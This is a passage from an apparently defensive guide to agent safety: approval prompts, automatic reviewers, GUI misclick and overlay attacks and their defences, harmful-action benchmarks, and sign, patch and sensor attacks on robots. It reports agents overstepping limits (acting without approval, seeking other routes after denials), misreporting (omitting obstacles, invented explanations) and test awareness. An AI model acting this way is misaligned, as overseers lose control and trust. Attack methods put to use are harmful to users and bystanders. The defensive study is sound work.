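| 995 harmless actions | about 991 | 995 × 0.004 ≈ 4 |

About half of the blocks would be correct, which is far better than the sound filters managed, mainly because the false positive rate is so low. But the chance that at least one overeager action gets through is

1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 61%

if the misses are independent. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9% and 30%, so the average number of overeager actions allowed could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5.

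The quick check alone would miss fewer, about 0.33 of the five, but it would wrongly block about 85 harmless actions. For an agent that writes code all day, those blocks would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove. An agent that makes ten payments a week could use the stricter setting with few interruptions.

#### Newer results

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It stopped 800 that a person had approved and missed only six that a person had refused. Its performance didn't decline over long sessions.

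Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because another model graded the harm.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the reviewer. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the project and its data, its miss rate on these artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The newer figures can't replace the 17% in the calculation because they come from different tests, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than a helpful action that goes slightly too far.

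Anthropic published all these results and sells the product, yet it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For other work, the case for an automatic reviewer is strong if the person it replaces is tired, but much weaker if that person is careful and sees a few important requests.

An owner who uses this design for office work should change two things. First, file edits should be reviewed. Skipping that review makes sense where programmers can reverse the edits, but at the invoice firm, moving a file into the "approved" folder triggers a payment. Second, a computer-use agent has to supply the name of the button from a source other than its own description, because a reviewer that sees only the proposed action learns almost nothing from click(640, 60).

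Some decisions shouldn't depend on a reviewer's judgement. Claude Code now has "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside address. The reviewer is designed never to approve these actions, even if the user asks for them, and administrators can add their own hard denies.

### What commercial agents asked in 2026

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner set up five commercial agents with new accounts, gave each some permissions and watched what happened under every available setting.

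| Agent | How it asked | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool | Sometimes approved its own action under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to files in a folder | The user couldn't revoke access once granted |
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | Asked before every action that a permission covered | No way to approve anything in advance |
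| ChatGPT agent mode | Never asked | No permission settings for its remote browser |
| Codex | Asked by default, with optional automatic review | Automatic review applied to every tool or none |

Michael and Roesner set email drafts to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, but Claude created a draft without asking. Its request to the email tool was labelled as not requiring approval. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the prompt. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft is harmless, but an approval setting misleads users about what is protected if the model sometimes guesses that it has permission instead of asking.

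When Cowork asked for permission to delete files, its warning indicated that starting a new task would end that permission. New tasks started without it, but the old task stayed in the history and still had the permission when reopened. Michael and Roesner found no way to end the access except through the operating system's controls, where available, or by removing the app.

ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers, took actions such as opening Gmail without the permission that the ordinary chat required. Even careful rules that a user had set for one mode did not protect them in the other.

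In August, Anthropic made automatic review the default for Claude Code users on individual and small-team plans, and in late October it began extending this to new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic announced the change openly, whereas Michael and Roesner had found the same thing happening without notice. Users who want to approve each action may now have to change a setting first.

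These products change often, so an owner should repeat the most important part of the walkthrough. The owner grants a permission, lets the agent use it, revokes it, then reopens the old session and asks for the same action again. If the agent still performs the action, the revocation didn't work.

### What a good prompt shows

A prompt should show the exact effect, target and amount, along with anything unusual. For the €900 invoice, it might read:

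```
PAY €900.00
To:       Brandt Paper, account ending 4471
Warning:  New account. Earlier payments went to the account ending 2093.
From:     Current account
This payment is final once the bank sends it.
```

[ Refuse ]     [ Pay €900.00 ]
```

A prompt that read only "Allow the agent to continue?" would be quicker to read but would give the owner nothing to check. The button names the payment, which makes a reflexive click a little harder. The warning compares the request with the firm's records, so the owner doesn't have to remember the old account number. Yan's prompts likewise described each action without recommending approval, and put the tool's technical name behind a "more info" icon.

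Software that the agent doesn't control should display the prompt and take its details from the request the bank will receive. An agent that writes its own prompt can describe a €900 payment as €90, by mistake or because an attacker has misled it. Tests of an unrelated system, also called *Janus* (2026), show why the source of the details matters. The system ties each approval to the exact proposal displayed and uses a fixed program to check loans against a limit. When a stand-in for the approver agreed to everything, the program refused every loan that the model had declared to be over the limit, but paid the seven for which the model had declared less than the amount requested.

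Operating systems already display some approval prompts themselves. In September, a journalist reported that Muse had read his private messages on a Mac without permission, which Meta disputed. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tried to read messages without permission using his own app, but macOS blocked it because the app lacked Full Disk Access. When he tried through Terminal instead, macOS displayed its own confirmation request, which an app can't reword. Reece also concludes that Muse invented its first explanation of how it got the messages, which is a reason to rely on a log kept by other software rather than an agent's own account of what it did.

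The timing of a prompt also matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those plan rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people read plans. The firm could ask the owner to approve a plan for collecting and checking the month's invoices, let the routine steps run, and ask again before each unusual payment.

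An approval should cover one action and expire soon. If the amount or account changes, the software should ask again, as Zhu and Wang's tickets require. If the user doesn't answer, the agent should not take the action.

### On screen, by voice and beside a robot

Yan and Anthropic tested on-screen approval prompts. The advice below for voice agents and robots is based on how those systems work, not on user studies.

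| | On screen | By voice | Beside a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person can check | Several details at once | One or two details at a time | The real object and the space around it |
| Likely mistake | Clicking out of habit | Forgetting the start of a long prompt, or saying "yes" to someone else | Approving the wrong object, or stepping into the robot's path afterwards |
| Useful design | A button that names the effect | A short read-back, with the rest sent to a phone | A picture of the object and the planned path, and a button outside the robot's reach |

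A computer-use agent can click the same buttons as the user, so if the approval prompt appears in an ordinary window on the desktop it controls, the agent could approve its own payment. The user should approve important actions on another device, such as a phone, or in a window that the operating system blocks the agent from operating.

Asking for approval by voice works for a payment of €50 to someone the owner knows, but it works badly for a list of eight files or for a bank account number, which few people can compare by ear with one they remember. The agent can instead say aloud that it needs approval and send the details to the owner's phone. This also avoids reading out a private address in a shared office.

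A person standing beside a robot can see things that are hard to describe in an approval prompt, such as a cup of coffee next to the box the robot is about to lift. But they can't see where the arm will go, and a prompt that only says "pick up the box" doesn't tell them. While it waits for approval, the robot should stand still and show which box it will lift and the space it will move through. If someone enters that space or moves the box after the approval, the robot should ask again, but stopping should not require approval.

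## Preventing wrong clicks and harmful actions on screen

An agent can carry out a different action from the one its owner approved, because a click acts on whatever is under the pointer. Suppose the owner of the invoice firm tells a computer-use agent to archive a supplier's old invoices. The "Delete" button is immediately to the right of "Archive" in the toolbar, and each is 20 pixels wide. The model chooses "Archive" but clicks 15 pixels too far to the right and deletes the invoices. No attacker was involved, and the agent's log may still show that it archived them.

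### Misjudging what is on the screen

Grounding means turning a phrase such as "the Archive button" into a position on the screen. ScreenSpot-Pro tests it on screenshots of professional software, where the controls are small and crowded. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the scores. GPT-4o found the right control 0.8% of the time. OS-Atlas, a small model built for grounding, found it 18.9% of the time, and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so 43.6% of the time.

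Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are far better at using a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completes 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a newer set of desktop tests, at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completes 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These scores cover whole tasks, so they don't show how many failures began with a wrong click. But 40 minutes of work can contain hundreds of clicks, and a single mistaken click on "Delete" can do harm.

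Liu and colleagues argue that wrong clicks are a security problem as well as a performance problem. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has the authority to do something and gets misled into using it wrongly. In a visual confused deputy, the misleading part is the picture. The model chooses an action

a = f(s′)

where s′ is the screen as the model perceives it. The failure occurs when the coordinates in a belong to one element on the real display, but the model meant to click another.

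An agent can click the wrong button because the model misreads an accurate screenshot, because someone has altered the screenshot, or because the screen changes before the click. To demonstrate the second cause, Liu and colleagues built a mock security dashboard with two buttons, "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials". A compromised program between the screen and the model swapped the images of the two buttons. The model clicked what looked like "Acknowledge Alert" and opened the dialog for resetting credentials. It could not have detected the swap from the screenshot, since both buttons were genuine images from the same dashboard. In the log, the attack looks like an ordinary misclick.

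### A check from outside the agent

Asking the model to look again is a weak safeguard, because the second look can repeat the first mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore place a separate program between the agent and the mouse. It makes two comparisons before each click:

- **Picture:** It cuts out the part of the screenshot around the click and compares it with stored pictures of permitted and restricted buttons.
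- **Text:** It compares the agent's stated reason for the click with stored examples of acceptable and unacceptable reasons.

Each comparison looks for the closest match on either side. In essence, the program calculates

margin = (similarity to the closest restricted example) − (similarity to the closest permitted example)

and blocks the click if either the picture or the text is closer to a restricted example. For the credentials button, the picture's margin was +0.46. The whole check takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics chip, which is negligible beside the seconds a model spends reasoning.

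| Test | Wrong or harmful clicks blocked | Correct or harmless clicks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1,040 simulated clicks on 260 real screenshots | 87.4% | 11.2% |
| 20 scenarios with plain buttons such as "Send" | 100% | 0% |
| 13 scenarios from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark | 7 of 7 | 2 of 6 |

Three-quarters of the simulated clicks were wrong, so the results in the first row would look much worse in daily use, where wrong clicks are rarer. If 20 clicks in 1,000 were wrong, the program would stop about 17 of them, but also about 110 of the 980 correct ones. Only about one block in seven would be justified, and a task with 50 correct clicks would be interrupted needlessly five or six times.

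The perfect score in the second row comes from the text comparison alone. The picture comparison caught none of these cases, since a grey "Send" button looks the same whatever it sends. But the test used reasons that were easy to tell apart, such as sending stolen API keys and sending the weekly status. An agent that mistook a confidential file for the weekly status would give the harmless reason, so the text comparison could miss the mistake.

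Only one of the program's seven catches in the OS-Harm scenarios was a real targeting error, a click on "Install Now" instead of "Cancel". The program blocked the other six because the buttons looked dangerous. It also blocked a legitimate "Send" and a deletion that the user had asked for, so it is better at recognising risky buttons than mistakes. In a related test on written instructions, examples collected for one kind of agent failed completely when used for another, and every harmless instruction was blocked. Each firm would therefore need examples from its own software.

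The check also judges each click separately and ignores typed text, so it would miss a harmful email body or a series of clicks that are dangerous only in combination. Liu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who tries to fool the comparison. The firm should also let the checking program take its own screenshot, because a compromised agent that supplies both the screenshot and the reasons can falsify both.

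### The observation-to-action gap

Even a model that reads the screen perfectly acts on a screenshot that is already seconds old. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reports an average gap of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and click, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds, over ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. Ten tasks give only a rough average, but an earlier study of Android agents found a similar range of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds.

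An agent can't see changes on the screen between taking a screenshot and clicking, whereas a person moving a mouse keeps watching and can stop if a window appears. A faster model shortens this gap, but a new window needs only tens of milliseconds to appear, so halving the average gap would still leave plenty of time for one to open.

Many of the changes involve no attack. A new email may push every message in the inbox down one line, so a click meant for a supplier's invoice opens the message above it. Buttons may move when a slow page finishes loading, or an update notice may cover half the window.

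Xu also tested deliberate changes. In one test, the agent had a checkout page open with a blue "Place Order" button at coordinates (140, 247). A hostile program on the same computer had prepared a window and kept it hidden. With the average gap in that test, the sequence was:

| Time | On the screen | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Checkout page, with no sign of the other window | Takes a screenshot |
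| 1.0 s | A window offering to confirm a $9,999 transfer appears over the button | Still reasons about the first picture |
| 4.1 s | The transfer window is in front | Clicks (140, 247) |
| Afterwards | The transfer window has received the click | Reports that it clicked "Place Order" |

The model identified the right button and returned the right coordinates, (140, 247). But the new window covered that point, extending from 100 to 310 pixels across and from 215 to 295 down, so the click went to the wrong window in all 45 trials with Claude.

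It did so in 57.8% of trials with GPT-4o and in none with Qwen3.6-plus, because those models aimed slightly lower on the button. The difference was luck, since Xu had positioned the window for Claude's clicks. A safety prompt or a filter for hostile text wouldn't help, because the model's input contained nothing hostile.

### Comparing the screen just before the click

Xu's defence, called PUSV, takes a second screenshot immediately before the click and cancels the action if any of three comparisons fails:

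1. **Around the click:** The program compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels in the two screenshots, using a standard measure of similarity in which 1 means identical. It cancels below 0.92.
2. **The rest of the screen:** It cancels if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably in brightness.
3. **The list of open windows:** It cancels if a new window has a title containing a word such as "security" or "alert".

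In the "Place Order" case, the similarity around the click fell to about 0.54, well below the limit. Harmless changes in Xu's trials left the similarity between 0.97 and 1.

PUSV stopped all 180 attacks on Claude that used overlays (135) or swapped windows (45), and added less than 0.1 seconds to each click. The two picture comparisons caught all of them. The window list caught none, and it couldn't have caught the swapped window, which was already on the list while it was hidden. A developer could start with the picture comparisons alone. The 180 trials cover only a handful of set-ups, which Xu repeated 15 times each.

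The defence failed almost completely against changes inside a web page. In that test, the attacker placed an invisible layer over the checkout page after the screenshot. The page looked exactly the same, but the click sent the order form to the attacker's address. PUSV stopped one of 45 attempts, and only because an unrelated animation changed some pixels.

Xu suggests also comparing the page's underlying code. Checking the browser's outgoing requests, as ceLLMate does, might help too, because the request goes to a different address even though the picture is unchanged.

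#### Limits of the defence

PUSV's most important limit is that Xu's attacker already runs code in the user's session. A program with that much access can often read the user's files or steal saved logins without the agent, so PUSV doesn't make an infected computer safe. Keeping untrusted programs off the agent's computer, or giving the agent its own virtual machine, protects better against this attacker. PUSV is probably more useful for preventing accidents.

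False alarms could be a nuisance on a busy screen. Xu found none in 30 harmless trials, but those ran on a quiet Ubuntu desktop. On a 1920-by-1080 screen, the 0.2% limit is only about 4,100 pixels, or a 64-by-64 square. An ordinary chat notification is bigger than that, and a video or a busy inbox would exceed the limit constantly. When a comparison fails, the agent should therefore look again and choose a new action rather than give up on the task. The firm can also turn off notifications on the agent's desktop and adjust the limits to its own software. Xu estimates that this adjustment would take about 30 harmless trials.

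The gap between the second screenshot and the click is far shorter than 6.51 seconds, but a program that waited for the check to finish could still act within it. Typing needs a further check, because keystrokes have no coordinates and go to whichever field is active. If a chat window becomes active while the agent is typing a customer's bank details, the details end up in the chat. The software should confirm which field is active before it types, and again before each step if the model has sent several actions as a batch.

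### Harmful actions under ordinary instructions

An agent can also cause harm by clicking exactly where it meant to, if the action itself is a bad idea. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) presents BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 such tasks in three groups of 30. The percentages below are averages over nine models, most of them from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

| Problem | Example | Set out to do it | Did it |
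|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the context | Share meeting notes with colleagues, though the file also contains private notes | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing | Run "the script" that tidies a folder, when the folder holds two scripts | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goal | Protect confidential files by letting every user read and change them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

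The headline figure of 80.8% measures how often the agents intended to take a harmful action. They completed the action about half as often, partly because nearly half of the contradictory tasks are impossible. Some weak models also look safer than they are because they fail at the harmful actions they attempt. Llama-3.2-11B set out to do the wrong thing in 88.8% of tasks but succeeded in only 17.7%, so a more capable model with the same tendency would do more damage.

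In the script example, agents often chose a script by its file name without opening either one, and the script they ran deleted every file. In another task, the user asked for 20,000 gigabytes of swap space (disk space used as extra memory) on a 54-gigabyte disk. When the normal settings didn't allow this, agents used powerful terminal commands, and some left the virtual machine unable to start.

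Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks through trial runs until they reliably produced this behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often agents go wrong in everyday work. On these tasks, telling agents to consider safety and feasibility lowered the average intention rate to 65.2%, and telling them to pause and reflect before each step lowered it to 61.4%. Claude Opus 4 improved most, from 63.3% to 21.1% with the second instruction.

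A warning can also change what an agent writes without changing what it does. In one run, o4-mini wrote that giving everyone access to the files was insecure, named a safer setting, and then typed the insecure command. A firm can't treat a sensible comment in the agent's reasoning as evidence that the next click is safe.

#### OS-BLIND

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, built a larger benchmark, OS-BLIND. All of its 300 tasks begin with a harmless request. In some, the danger is already on the screen, such as a phishing site or a false pop-up. In others, the danger is in the result, such as when the agent sends someone outside the firm a document that contains passwords.

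Each agent attempted every task three times, and a task counted as unsafe if any attempt caused harm. The open models averaged an unsafe rate of more than 90%, compared with 73.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 48.0% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

Each task was attempted three times, so the rates are higher than a user would see in a single attempt. Opus caused harm at least once in 144 tasks, and in 89 of these it did so on all three attempts. In the other 55 it caused harm once or twice, so its rate for a single attempt was between 36% and 42%. The 89 tasks with repeated harm are more worrying, because rerunning them gave no sign that the harm was a fluke.

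Ding and colleagues trace the Claude models' failures to different points in the work. Sometimes the agent did not check for danger, as when it ran a project's set-up script because the accompanying instructions seemed professional. Sometimes it understood what it saw and carried on, as when Opus read an abusive message word for word and forwarded it, apparently because it was only passing the message along. In other cases the danger was disguised, as with false pop-ups. Opus recognised many that Sonnet accepted, and its unsafe rate was 44%, compared with 94% for Sonnet.

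When either model refused a task, it nearly always did so at the first step and rarely reconsidered later. But an agent may not open a dangerous document until the tenth step, so a check at the start of a task can't replace one before each important action.

Splitting the work between models made unsafe behavior more common. In the CoAct-1 system, one model divides the task and another does the clicking. Whether Sonnet or GPT-5 did the planning, the clicking model received only fragments such as "type the user name", which look harmless. The unsafe rate was 92.7% with GPT-5 planning and Sonnet clicking, compared with 73.0% for Sonnet alone.

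To test the cause, Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused on its own and gave it the list of fragments instead of the original request. The unsafe rate rose from 27.9% to 79.1%. Developers who split an agent, as in many fixed-plan designs, should send both the user's original request and the current step to whatever checks the clicks.

Existing defences had mixed results. On 50 tasks on which Opus had always acted unsafely, a safety instruction cut its unsafe rate from 100% to 50%, but cut Sonnet's only from 98% to 84%. MirrorGuard, which monitors an agent's reasoning and rewrites it when it detects danger, cut one open model's rate from 100% to 24%. In a separate test, however, MirrorGuard refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks, a rate few firms would accept.

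### Newer models

The models in BLIND-ACT and OS-BLIND are now old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests in realistic email, browser, sales and project software. The tasks contain vague instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval. The table gives the percentage of unwanted outcomes.

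| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with the policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's, which was already low. It did not reduce how often Astra sent data to the wrong place, perhaps because an agent has no reason to ask if it hasn't detected that it picked the wrong file. A rate of 4.3% is still far too high for an agent with unlimited access to a bank account, even if the tasks were unusually hard.

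Astra was also less likely than Sol to look for another route after an "access denied" error or a similar warning. It did so in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

Astra's rates may be low partly because it can recognise when it is being tested. Transformer reports that Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and found so much awareness of being tested that Apollo didn't consider the model's good behaviour in those tests substantial evidence of alignment. A newer release can also behave worse than the one before it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's wishes in coding work more often than GPT-5.5 did.

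GPT-6.2 followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's summary that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. An agent that couldn't open one of 40 invoices might therefore report the archive as finished without mentioning the missing one, so the firm should count the files itself.

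### A checklist before each important action

Suppose the firm's customer database lists Brandt Paper twice, and the owner asks the agent to delete the duplicate. Software outside the model can check four things before the agent clicks "Delete".

| Check | What the software compares | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Right window | The window in front, according to the operating system, and the one the step needs | A backup tool has opened in front of the database |
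| Right element | The area around the click now and in the agent's screenshot; the button's name and the record it belongs to | The list has moved, and the click would delete Brandt Printing |
| Expected effect | The change the agent predicted and the change the program is about to make | The dialog says "Delete 41 records?" |
| A way to undo | The action and the firm's means of reversing it | The database has no recycle bin, and the last backup is a week old |

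The second check has to read which record the button belongs to as well as the button's name, because every row in the list may have its own "Delete". The software should preferably get this from the structured description of the window. If there is no such description, the picture comparison can still show that nothing has moved, but not that the agent chose the right row.

For the third check, the agent states the effect of its action beforehand in a form that software can test: the number of records will fall from 812 to 811, and no invoice will lose its customer. The software compares this with the owner's request, which allows only one deletion, and counts the records again after the click. This check would also help when a requested action contradicts its purpose. If the owner asks the agent to protect a folder by changing its permissions, the software can compare who has access now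 with who would have it after the change, and stop the agent if the list would grow.

Undoing an agent's mistakes takes more preparation than it usually gets. Pressing Ctrl+Z is itself an action on the screen, and in the wrong window it reverses something else. It's safer to give the agent only actions that can be reversed. For example, it can move files to a recycle bin that it can't empty, save emails as drafts or send them with a delay, and work on a copy of a spreadsheet. Before a large change, the software can save a snapshot of the whole virtual machine. Someone should restore from a snapshot at least once before relying on it.

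Restoring the computer doesn't reverse anything already sent from it, such as an email or a payment. Asking the recipient to delete the email or the supplier to return the payment doesn't count as undoing the action either. If the fourth check finds no reliable way to undo an action, the agent should wait for the owner's approval or not take the action.

The agent should run all four checks before it saves, sends, pays, deletes, installs or changes who has access. For scrolling through a list or opening a menu, a quick image comparison is enough. Each comparison takes less than 0.1 seconds, so 300 of them would add less than half a minute to a 40-minute task. If any check fails, the agent should take a new screenshot and plan the step again. After two or three failures in a row, it should stop and show the owner what it was trying to do, with both screenshots side by side.

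## Keeping signs, images and wording from redirecting a robot

A robot acts on what its camera shows, so anyone who can put something in front of the camera can influence what the robot does. Suppose the invoice firm buys a robot to put incoming parcels on shelves. A sender could print a note on a parcel telling the robot to leave it by the street door. A patterned sticker, a misspelt order or a laser aimed at the camera can also make the robot do the wrong thing, even with no readable instruction to do so.

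The two main robot designs fail differently. A language-model planner may read the note and add the street door to its plan, where a program can still detect it. A vision-language-action model can go wrong without following any written instruction, and it usually produces no plan to check.

### Signs that misdirect a planner

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tests signs on systems in which a model processes camera images and issues commands in words. The attacker never touches the robot or its software, but knows the robot's standing instructions and can try out signs on the same model beforehand.

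In the first task, a drone must make an emergency landing on the safer of two roofs, and the sign is on the other. In the second, a car waits while people cross the road, and the sign tells it to drive on or turn. In the third, a drone searches for a police car, and the sign labels an ordinary car as police. The table gives the percentage of images in which the model gave the attacker's answer. The researchers hadn't used these images to design the signs.

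| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Finding the police car | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |

InternVL, a small open model, often gave the wrong answer even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points in the driving task. The paper's headline rate for the police-car task is 95.5%, but the highest rate in its results tables is 92.5%. In a flight simulator, the drone always chose the safe roof until the researchers put a "Safe to land" sign on the unsafe one, where it then landed in 92% of runs.

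Burbano and colleagues also printed signs for a small robot car that had stopped behind another vehicle. GPT-4o ordered the car to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the vehicle ahead, 92.5% with the sign beside it and 4.3% without a sign. InternVL did so in 54.3% of cases with the sign on the vehicle, 42.1% with it beside the vehicle and 17.4% without one. These rates count the models' orders in response to camera images, not collisions.

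The choice of words mattered more than the sign's appearance. In the landing task, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours worked against GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for poorly chosen words in optimised colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and mixed Spanish and English also worked, so a filter for English phrases would miss some attacks.

Ordinary printed notes can also redirect a robot's planning model. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put 20 different notes on a table where a robot was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They showed photographs of the table to three models but did not run a robot. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

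Plain labels such as "Default fruit basket" never redirected the robot. Notes that claimed to come from an operator or a safety system worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the user worded the order. Surprisingly, notes that tried to rewrite the sorting rule worked only when the order spelled out that rule. They then succeeded in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini.

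An attack's success rate is roughly the chance that the model mentions the note in its reasoning, multiplied by the chance that it then obeys:

GPT-4o: 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 27%
Qwen: 0.242 × 0.207 ≈ 5%

GPT-4o was protected mainly because it overlooked notes, since it obeyed most of the ones it mentioned. A later model that reads small text better could be easier to mislead, unless it also gets better at rejecting what it reads. The models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current planners.

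Earlier research concentrated on users who use prompts to make a robot do harm. Samarakoon and colleagues cite two systems from 2024. RoboPAIR automated the search for such prompts and subverted both simulated and real robots. BadRobot used methods such as role-play. A robot that ignored signs would still be vulnerable to these attacks, because the harmful order comes from the user.

### Small changes to the order

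A vision-language-action model can put an object in the wrong place because of one misspelt word. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) looked for small changes to an instruction that would send the robot to a destination the attacker chose. The altered instruction still had to read like the original and couldn't name the new destination. In their example, the user asks for a bowl to go on the stove, the attacker adds a letter to "stove", and the robot puts the bowl on a plate.

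The tests covered nine models in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm does household tasks. The attack succeeded in 82.8% to 97.5% of cases, depending on the model, and changed about 3.4 characters on average. These rates cover only tasks where the model could carry out both the original order and the attacker's when asked plainly. The attack also worked on a real SO-100 arm.

These rates don't apply to ordinary typing mistakes. The attacker tries many versions of the order on the same model in the same scene and keeps those that move the arm towards the chosen destination. The altered word then affects the whole movement, because the model reads the order again each time it chooses its next actions. Puthumanaillam and colleagues show that the robot's final distance from a route that reaches the attacker's goal is at most

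L × Σ α^(K−1−k) × ε_k

K is the number of steps, and ε_k is the difference at step k between the robot's action and the action that would follow the attacker's route. L measures how strongly actions affect the robot's position, and α measures how much a difference can grow from one step to the next. If α is 1.1 and there are 20 steps, a difference at the first step counts about six times as much as one at the last. So a monitor that checks which object the arm is approaching is probably most useful early in the movement.

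In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to make a robot fail, without choosing where the robot would end up. The model's edits lowered the average success rate of six vision-language-action models in LIBERO from 93.9% to 73.3%. Attack models trained for other goals made the robot's action sequences 55% longer and increased violations, such as collisions and excessive force, by 33%.

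Most of the drop in success came from tasks where the objects stay in the same places and only the instruction changes. Success on those tasks fell from 100% to 51.1%, probably because the robot can't tell what to do from the image alone. Each model attempted only 15 episodes of this kind, so one episode changes its score by almost seven percentage points. SABER's attacker trained against one model and then succeeded against others on new tasks, whereas the redirection attack needs a new search for each scene.

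### Stickers, objects and sensor interference

An attacker can also change what a robot sees without changing its instructions. Wang, Xu and Li (2026) studied patches, printed patterns designed to mislead a model, in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. An attacker can design a patch on a public model and use it against robots that run adapted versions of that model, even on different tasks.

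In LIBERO simulations, seven kinds of patch cut OpenVLA's success rate to 10% or less, compared with 53% to 78% without a patch. Another model, π0, was much more resistant to two of the three patches tested on it. On a real arm, OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. Some patches look like a second robot arm to the model, while others hide the real one.

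An attacker may be able to interfere with a robot without using a conspicuous sticker. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a patterned ball in the robot's view, which reduced the average success rates of two models by 31.2% to 39.9% in tests that included real robots. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) generated patches that steer a robot towards actions the attacker chooses and look natural enough that people nearby may not notice them.

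Other attacks interfere with the sensors themselves. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues) tested six attacks on cameras and two on microphones. The camera attacks used lasers, projected images, electromagnetic interference, and ultrasound that confuses image stabilisation. On a real Franka arm, four vision-language-action models together completed 33 of 40 trials without an attack, but only 12 of 240 during the camera attacks. The arm dropped objects, grasped the wrong ones, collided with things or moved erratically.

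Lu and colleagues report that the simulated and real results agreed closely, but π0 did much worse on the real arm. Under the strongest simulated ultrasound attack, it completed 31% to 83% of tasks, depending on the task set. On the real arm, it completed one of ten. A good score in simulation is therefore weak evidence that a robot can cope with damaged images.

### Why a spoken refusal doesn't show that the robot stayed still

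A robot's speech and its motor commands are separate outputs, and they can conflict unless a program links them. The parcel robot's planner might generate the reply "I can't leave parcels by the street door" and still send a plan to go there, and the motor controller uses only the plan.

GPT-4o showed a related mismatch between its warning and its order in the robot-car test. It wrote that the car might collide with something if it moved forward, then ordered the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

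Vision-language-action models can ignore words altogether. In one of the microphone attacks, Lu and colleagues added an instruction to ignore the order and not move. In simulation, the model π0-fast still completed 64% to 98% of tasks, about as many as without the attack. On the real arm, π0 and π0-fast each completed nine of ten trials despite the microphone attack. In another simulated test, OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.6% of one set of tasks without receiving any order, apparently because it could infer the task from the picture.

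Telling the model to stop is no substitute for a control that cuts off movement. A tester should count a refusal as successful only if the motor log shows no forbidden command and the robot's sensors show no forbidden movement. If the planner refuses, the software should also cancel any queued movements.

### Accepting orders only from a designated channel

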